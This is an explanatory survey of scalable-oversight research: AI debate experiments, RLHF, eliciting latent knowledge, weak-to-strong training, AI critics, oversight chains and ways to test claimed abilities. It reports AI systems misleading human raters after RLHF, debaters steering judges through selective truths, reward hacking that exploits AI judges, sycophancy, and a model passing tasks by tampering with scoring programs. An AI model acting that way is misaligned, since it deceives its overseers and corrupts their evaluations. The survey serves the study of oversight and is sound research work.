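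Researchers have found problems that two opposing debaters can never learn to solve, but two cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters still raise objections, but they choose the ones that will teach them most about what the judge accepts. Competition may therefore be a poor way to learn, even if it is useful for exposing lies.

The judge's errors can also do disproportionate harm. In ordinary learning of this kind, a few wrong labels cause roughly the same number of additional mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed debate problems in which each wrong verdict can cause many mistakes, with no limit on how many. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less harm on real questions. But a judge who is right 99% of the time could, in principle, train a system that is wrong far more than 1% of the time.

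### Steering a judge without lying

Even a debater who never lies chooses which facts to mention, in what order, and how to describe them. Suppose two systems debate whether a bridge is safe, and the honest one wins. It might have chosen only true statements that also made a particular contractor look good. The judge would reach the right verdict on the bridge but also think better of the contractor, whom the debate was never meant to assess.

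In Holland and colleagues' model of debate, one side has to report probabilities. If the judge accepts anything within one percentage point of the truth, a debater could report a 70% chance as 70.5% to hint at one thing or 69.5% to hint at another. Doubling these biases roughly quadruples the information they carry, until there is nothing left to reveal.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues suggest testing whether a debater's errors tend to go in the same direction across rounds. One report of 70.5% means little, but twenty reports that are all slightly too high would be suspicious. This test gives the judge more work and catches only this form of steering. It would not reveal that a debater had chosen its facts to make the contractor look good.

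### Tests with hidden information

In 2018 AI systems could not yet hold a useful debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues had them argue about handwritten digits. Both debaters could see the image and took turns revealing single pixels to a simple image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels. The liar had to name a false digit in advance and keep to it, and without that rule accuracy fell to 74.4%.

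Later experiments replaced the image with a long story. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Julian Michael and colleagues ran such debates between people in 2023 and compared them with consultancies, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Zhang and colleagues note that judges made many of their mistakes in these consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

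In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. After a debate, human judges answered questions about a story correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected more persuasive debaters. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, who argued without an opponent, and became less accurate as a result. Persuasive skill seems much safer when an equally skilled opponent argues back.

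These results are encouraging, but hiding a story from judges is a poor substitute for having them judge a more intelligent system. The judges lacked information, not ability, since they could have understood the story if they had read it. The experimenters' software also confirmed that quotations were genuine, so one well-chosen sentence could settle a dispute. A superintelligence's reasons for recommending a tax policy might not include anything a person could check so easily.

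Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates with and without hidden text in 2024, using language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But on subjects such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. The comparison with the judge alone is more important because a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without improving on the judge's own answers.

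### Testing people who start with the wrong belief

Irving and colleagues worried that people might keep a false belief whatever the debaters said. Two recent studies measured what people believed before and after hearing the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology.

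| Study | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, consultants, who argued only one side, lowered accuracy most among people who held mainstream beliefs. When the consultant disagreed with them, these people's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, because many were persuaded to give up a correct answer.

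Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. The researchers relied on the model knowing more about the topics than non-experts, rather than giving anyone access to a hidden text. This is closer to the situation that debate is meant for. They also arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

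The gain from debate looks larger than it was, because the judges started below chance. Each question had two answers, so tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates. With that many judges, a final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 68%. The judges improved by a statistically significant amount, but the experiment doesn't establish that they ended up more accurate than a coin toss. The nine-point difference from the consultancy group's final score could also be due to chance.

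Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debaters had not discussed. Accuracy on those was 58.4%, which again was not significantly better than guessing.

Combining several judges' answers looks more promising. Irving and colleagues had suggested taking a majority vote, and Carro and colleagues tried this by grouping the answers of people who had judged separately. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 74% of judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% of all judges.

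### When the judge is another AI system

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI systems to judge most debates. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. Among judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than random guessing.

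*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate was the most successful for a given difference in ability, but all four became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. This is a bad sign for overseeing a superintelligence, although the results come from games that current systems can play.

Debate may still be useful for training AI systems before it is good enough to settle questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI system writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that training with debate makes systems less likely to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in how the judge scores them. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical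 reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

### Do judges reward truth or persuasion?

A debater wins by convincing the judge, so training a system to debate also trains it to persuade. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than them at persuading and deceiving. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds dangerous". They answered that an opponent could expose any manipulation, and that short statements would leave little room for it.

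The danger is already real. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, whereas a debate sets two AI systems against each other, so their result doesn't show that debate will fail. If both systems are equally persuasive, their skill might cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. Khan and colleagues' results support this, since judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But those judges could rely on genuine quotations, which gave the honest side an advantage it might not have elsewhere.

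Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges discuss a debate, and found that copies of the same model did not hold on to correct answers better than wrong ones. In groups of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers had told the judges what to believe at the start, so the copies may have been following instructions instead of weighing arguments.

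A direct test would pair a strong debater with a weaker one and give the strong debater the false answer half the time. If judges usually sided with the strong debater even when it was wrong, debate would be safe only between closely matched systems. Irving and colleagues propose using two copies of the same system, which makes the debaters equally skilled. But this doesn't make the two answers equally easy to defend, and a false answer that the judge already believes may take much less skill to argue for.

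## What happens when people train and grade systems whose work they cannot check?

In a debate, an opponent can at least object to a false answer that the judge finds appealing, but ordinary training has no opponent. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

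Training a model on human ratings rewards correct answers only as far as raters can recognise them. Suppose raters approve of 60% of wrong answers that sound confident and 20% of wrong answers that sound hesitant. A model that can't solve a problem can then triple its chance of approval by sounding confident. Training can therefore teach the model to sound confident when it can't solve a problem, even if nobody intends deception.

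### Raters who became worse at judging

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. People then judged the outputs without being told whether each came from before or after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a story. Ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

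For the stories, the researchers tried one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
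|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, people judging the story answers did worse than chance. The trained models made up more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test people wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was much easier to find.

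Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the software cut them to fewer than 500 before the model was given them in training. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't judge whether an answer was correct.

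Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human judgements or the programming experiment, which had a milder version of the same problem. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of a realistic design, though the original paper hadn't mentioned it.

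People accepted more wrong answers after the training, but the story experiment is poor evidence that normal RLHF causes this. The experiment also differs from the situation people would face with a superintelligence, which would know the answer when its raters didn't. Neither team reports trying the closest test, in which the model could read the whole story but the reward model could not.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the underlying risk, and note that the problem has appeared in commercial systems trained on user feedback. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became too flattering. The company said one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

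### The vault and the camera

Grading only the answers that raters are sure about might not be enough to avoid these mistakes, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated machinery. The owner can't follow what the machinery does, but can watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people.

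Some sequences of actions might look good only because they put a fake image in front of the camera. To forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the fake image. The predictor therefore contains information that would change the owner's mind but doesn't appear on the screen. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a system to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

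An obvious approach is to add a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on cases where they are certain of the answer. But the reporter could learn to be either a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe.

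| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last case separates the two methods, and people can't label it correctly because they don't know the theft happened. More cameras would help at first, but a system that searches for plans that look good would, in effect, also search for ways to fool the new cameras.

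### Attempts to get the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case in which it would fail. One plausible failure is enough to rule out a method. They used this demanding standard because they worried that methods that work on current systems might suddenly fail on more capable ones.

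Several proposals try to find better training data. In one, a trusted person operates the vault and secretly tampers with the camera. An observer might not think of the method used, but the operator can still label the example correctly. Training on these labels would penalise a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter could instead simulate a very thorough observer who checks for every method a person could think of. That reporter would pass every test and still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands.

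AI assistants could teach people the physics they need to check a system's work. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a system to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one to explain it. A system might learn to predict how proteins fold, for example, long before anyone could train one to explain why each protein folds as it does. People could also try to adopt whatever model of the world gives the best predictions. But that model might not contain anything they recognise as a diamond, for example, so they would have to work out which of its parts to ask about.

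Other proposals keep the same data but penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What to penalise | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a huge, unfamiliar model could be even more complicated |
| Computing time | The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is | Simulating a person may be cheap on the questions used in training |
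| Waiting for the predicted video | An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs | A reporter may learn early that the camera will fool people, before it is clear whether a theft occurs |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator could memorise its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

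Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty on computing time was the most hopeful approach, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might make honesty the faster method. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then held a competition. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most entries explored approaches the organisation had already considered.

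### What later work on ELK found

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable, whether or not it is true. They call a system that answers as its evaluator would an "evaluation simulator". If the evaluator is a person, this is a human simulator.

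The first theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes in training follow a pattern the system can learn. Suppose an engineer wrongly approves programs with a certain kind of bug, and these programs make up 3% of the training examples. A system that reports every bug it finds will score at most 97%, while one that has learned which bugs the engineer misses can score 100%. Every system that gets the best possible training score will therefore be the evaluation simulator.

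The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The honest system and the simulator then score equally well in training. If the training method isn't biased toward one of them, it may produce either.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that such a method can't guarantee an honest system, not that it will produce a dishonest one. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others, such as those that are easier to learn, but nobody knows whether this makes honesty more likely in a system far more capable than its evaluators. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the case where the system has no concept of a diamond.

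Experiments on models' internal workings have given mixed results. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. On a standard measure, the best probe recovered 89% of the accuracy lost when the name appeared, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

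Wen and colleagues had less success with a kind of probe that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own models. But a probe can find only what a model represents, and these small models may not have represented their answers as wrong.

In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained language models to use a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. One of the most effective ways to uncover the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. These models are useful test cases because the researchers knew the secret and could recognise it. With a superintelligence, people might not know which fact to look for or be able to tell whether they had found it.

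### Can a weak teacher train a stronger student?

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a way to study this problem before superhuman systems existed. They let a small AI model play the part of the human supervisor and a much larger one the part of the superhuman system:

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and measured its accuracy.
2. The small model answered new questions, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those answers.
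3. They separately trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

If the large model merely imitated its teacher, it would end up about as accurate as the small one. The researchers measured how far it went beyond this with the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 72%, and the large model scores 80% when it learns from correct answers. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 60%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means it scores as well as the model that learned from correct answers.

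The students consistently beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. In predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, the PGR rarely exceeded 20%. This is worrying because RLHF depends on this kind of prediction.

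The students could do better than their teachers because they already had much of the relevant ability. A large model trained on a lot of text can already represent whether a sentence is positive or negative, and even flawed labels may be enough to show it that this is the task. Also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagreed, strengthened this effect. On the language tasks, it raised the PGR for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher to nearly 80%. But the same reward would reinforce a confident student's mistakes, and it didn't help as much on other tasks.

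Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, large models may be bad at copying a small model's errors, whereas a superhuman system might be very good at predicting human errors, because the text it learned from is full of them. It would then be more likely to become a human simulator. Second, the large models had already been trained on many human discussions of tasks like those in the experiment. A superhuman system might learn its most important abilities in some other way, and human labels might then be less able to elicit them.

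Calculating the PGR requires correct answers, both to score the student and to find its best possible accuracy. If people supervised a superintelligence on questions they couldn't answer, they would have no way to tell whether they had recovered 80% of its ability or none.

In 2025 Jiaxin Wen, who had led the study of misled raters, and other colleagues tested a method that needs no teacher. They had a model search for a set of labels that were logically consistent and that it could predict from one another, then trained the model on those labels. On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. It failed to teach arbitrary preferences that the model had no reason to treat as important, such as a preference for poems that mention the sun. Labels that match what people believe can also be consistent, even if some of those beliefs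 are false, so this method might still produce a human simulator.

### Dividing the work and adding critics

People can also use AI systems to help them judge other AI systems. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving each part to a copy of an AI assistant. The developers train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person then uses copies of the new assistant for harder questions. If each question splits into ten parts, after three rounds the assistant can answer questions that would otherwise need a thousand small pieces of work.

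Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to grading. To judge a proposed tax reform, for example, people might use one assistant to check the revenue estimates and another to summarise evidence from other countries. They would have trained those assistants on simpler tasks that they could grade themselves.

OpenAI tried a form of this in 2021 by training a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, so people could grade each step without reading the book. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the model's book summaries as highly as the average human-written summary. Some read more like lists of events than accounts of the story, perhaps because a theme that runs through a whole book may not be visible in any single passage.

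Like debate, the method works only for tasks that split into parts people can judge. Christiano and colleagues doubted that amplification and recursive reward modelling would solve ELK even without their other difficulties, because the assistants might be unable to explain everything the predictor had learned without using too many resources.

AI critics are simpler, because they only have to point out problems. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who read a model's criticisms noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. But it also invented problems, and people working with it made fewer false complaints than it did alone.

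A person can often confirm a criticism by looking at the line of code it mentions, even if they would never have found the bug themselves. It is much less informative when a critic finds no problem in a superintelligence's work, because the critic may have missed one. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested help from critics on errors subtle enough to mislead people.

Overseers can also limit what a system does without understanding its plans. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several weaker overseers score each action against a safe alternative, such as doing nothing. The more their scores for the two differ, the more points the system loses. This penalty rises after each harmful action and falls slightly after each harmless one. With a target of one harmful action in 20, for instance, the penalty might rise by 0.095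 after harm and fall by 0.005 otherwise, so one harmful action raises it as much as 19 harmless ones lower it.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm won't exceed the target, even if the system is hostile. In their experiments, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was trying to write unsafe code. But the method adjusts only if someone finds out after each action whether it caused harm, so it would not respond to a theft hidden by a perfect fake image. A limit on the average rate also offers little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic.

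### Longer chains and shared mistakes

People might be able to supervise a slightly superhuman system, which could supervise a more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Each step would be riskier the larger the difference in ability, as the 2025 comparison of four oversight games showed. In that study, Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models play an overseer trying to stop or expose an opponent. They measured general ability in Elo points and estimated how often the overseer would win against an opponent 400 points stronger:

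| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberately planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who chose between two answers by coin toss would also be right half the time.

Dividing a large gap into smaller steps makes each step safer but adds more steps that can fail. If four steps of 100 points replaced one step of 400 in debate, each would have to succeed about 85% of the time to match the single step's 51.7% success rate. Even a chain of five steps that each succeeded 95% of the time would fail almost a quarter of the time. These figures are rough guides at best, since nobody knows how to place a superintelligence on the same scale or whether the trends would continue that far.

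The calculation for a chain also assumes that failures are independent. The benefit of using several overseers at once depends on the same assumption. If three critics each independently miss a tenth of all flaws, all three will miss only one flaw in 1,000. But if they share the same blind spots, all three will miss one in ten, and adding more critics with those blind spots won't help.

AI models tend to share mistakes, perhaps because they learn from similar data. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one well-known set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among three wrong options, they would have agreed only about a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found the same trend that year,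 and found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Agreement between several AI overseers is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and may become weaker still as models improve.

### Testing the people instead

Even if critics and chains of overseers worked well, the people at the end of the process might gradually stop understanding the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in publicly available AI software from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI authorship and by 54% for other code. Better code may have needed fewer comments, but the amount of code that regular contributors typically submitted also almost tripled over the same period.

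Comprehension audits are a proposed form of oral examination in which auditors would question a research team for perhaps 90 minutes. The team would get little warning, so that its members couldn't learn the material just for the meeting. For every important part of the work, at least one member would have to explain its design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. The team would also need to be familiar with the findings and how it had analysed them. Members could use AI only to find and display their work, and would have to show that they had understood the work when they approved it.

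A team could fail because of a single critical gap in its understanding. The company would then have to halt that piece of work and pause the release of every system that depended on it, including for internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the company would withdraw the affected releases and suspend the department's permission to make new ones. It would not punish individuals, because punishment would encourage them to hide what they didn't know.

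Auditors could notice a widespread loss of understanding without examining every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. A rare gap in a crucial project could therefore go unnoticed unless the auditors had some reason to look there.

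No company has yet tried these audits. Companies racing to release new systems would be under pressure to weaken the audits, and auditors who depended on those companies for money or access might hesitate to fail anyone. The audits also don't require teams to explain a model's inner workings, so a team could pass by explaining exactly how it had trained a model and still not know whether the model reports what it knows or what its raters would believe.

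## How could people test an ability that a system claims to have?

People can measure what a system achieves even if they can't explain how it works. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky points out that spectators can predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win, even though they can't predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer of the result and less sure of the next move.

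Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The spectator therefore makes the same forecast of either program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win far more often. An unexpected move is probably a good one that the spectator overlooked if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

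An AI system that gives strange advice could be like either program. People may be unable to tell which by studying the advice, so they have to see what happens when someone follows it. Chess suits this kind of test because nobody disputes who won, and anyone still unsure can watch another hundred games.

People can sometimes recognise ability without knowing what it is being used for. Yudkowsky imagines finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. Engineers could tell that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity, and infer that the builders were highly intelligent, without knowing what the machine did.

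### Tests and what they require

For abilities that people lack, testers need a way to recognise success that doesn't depend on doing the task themselves.

| Test | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answers | The tester hides a fraud in a set of accounts and asks the system to find it | A realistic problem whose answer the system has never seen |
| Problems that are easy to check | The tester asks for the factors of a large number | A quick, reliable check |
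| Sealed predictions | An outsider stores the system's forecasts until events settle them | Clear outcomes, a complete record and time to wait |
| Blind comparison with experts | A grader scores diagnoses from doctors and the system without knowing whose they are | Cases with a known true answer, and answers in the same format |
| Experiments run by others | Another laboratory follows the system's instructions | Full instructions and independent materials |

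Testers can set problems that they couldn't solve themselves but already know the answers to. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a moment, and the tester can then ask the system for the factors. A system that found them would have an ability that nobody has publicly demonstrated. But this method works for few abilities. Someone testing diplomatic skill would struggle to invent a realistic crisis with a known right answer.

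New problems also help testers rule out memorisation. In July 2025 OpenAI gave an experimental model the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The model worked under contest conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that it solved five problems and that former medallists graded its answers anonymously. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody outside the company had confirmed the result when OpenAI announced it.

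A tester who uses sealed predictions has to keep all of them, including the bad ones. If 1,024 copies of a system each filed a different set of answers to the same ten yes-or-no questions, one copy would get all ten right even if none of them knew anything. A company that published only that copy's answers would seem to have built an extraordinary forecaster.

The scoring should also reward honest estimates. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a system correctly believes that an event is 90% likely. If it reports 90%, its average score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. If it exaggerates and reports 100%, its average is 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1², or 0.10, which is slightly worse.

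A blind comparison prevents graders from favouring or penalising an answer because an AI wrote it. But graders who can't recognise the right answer may still prefer whichever one sounds more convincing. To avoid this in a test of diagnosis, the tester could use scans from patients whose biopsies have since established the diagnosis, provided the system has never seen the results.

### What twenty answers can establish

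Suppose a system claims that it can tell from a scan whether a growth is cancerous with 90% accuracy, while specialists manage 60%. The tester gives it 20 new scans and it gets 18 right. To weigh this evidence, the tester can compare how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the system were only as good as the specialists:

1. Each right answer is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times as likely if the claim is true.
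2. Each wrong answer is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, times as likely if the claim is true.
3. If the cases are independent, the tester can multiply these numbers together. Eighteen right answers and two wrong ones give 1.5¹⁸ × 0.25², which is about 92.

The result therefore favours the claim over specialist-level ability by about 92 to 1. The odds that the claim is true also depend on how plausible it was before the test. If the tester had thought specialist-level ability 99 times as likely as the claimed ability, the two would now be almost equally likely.

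Wrong answers count heavily. With 16 right answers out of 20, the ratio would fall to about 2.6 to 1. With 15, the evidence would favour specialist-level ability by about 2.3 to 1, even though the system had scored 75%.

The calculation also compares only two possibilities. A system with 80% accuracy would be much better than the specialists but not as good as it claimed, and 18 right answers favour 90% over 80% by only about 2 to 1. The tester would need many more scans to distinguish between them. And if the system had seen the biopsy results, even a perfect score would be weak evidence of its ability to read scans.

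Selective reporting can also make a system look more accurate than it is. A system with 60% accuracy has only about a 1 in 277 chance of getting at least 18 of 20 right. But if a company ran 100 separate tests and published the best one, the chance that the published score would be that high is about 30%. Testers should therefore announce each test in advance and publish the result whatever it is.

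### Measuring the strongest systems

A score depends on the test conditions as well as on the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for the model on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps available as it works.

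Both scores may be accurate. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since the standard harness doesn't favour any of them, but someone who had seen only that score would have underestimated what Astra can do with suitable software. The higher score is better evidence of that ability, though it is so close to 100% that the test can hardly measure further improvement.

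Test scores are harder to interpret when a model cheats. The research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its "time horizon". In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of counting cheating, and cautioned that the figures were not robust.

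The counting rule can change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It completes four properly, fails two, and passes the other four by tampering with the scoring program. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its time horizon is under eight hours. If the tester accepts the passes, the rate is 80%, and if they discard the four runs with cheating, it is 67%. In both cases the time horizon is over eight hours. None of these rules is clearly right. The model may have cheated because it couldn't do the tasks, or because cheating was quicker.

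Testers can also use unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak. In September 2026 Epoch AI was testing systems on open problems from the long list left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A solution to one of these would be strong evidence of ability, particularly if a proof assistant had checked it. Testers would learn much less from a failure, because if a system solved 3 problems out of 50, nobody would know whether the other 47 were slightly too hard for it or impossible.

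Testers also have to check that the problems are unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This showed a useful ability to search the literature, but OpenAI's researchers had presented it as an ability to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians.

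It also matters who runs the test and which version of the system takes it. OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath test, which people had thought was independent, and its funding became public only after one of its models had achieved a record score. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* also reports that the final version of OpenAI's o3 model did worse than the preview version had when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on an earlier ARC test.

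### A proof that outsiders could not read

Outsiders can't test a claimed ability when a company announces a result but withholds the evidence. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous piece of mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists in this sense, but published neither the 1,147-page written proof nor the Lean version. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, quotes the company as saying that it had the written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

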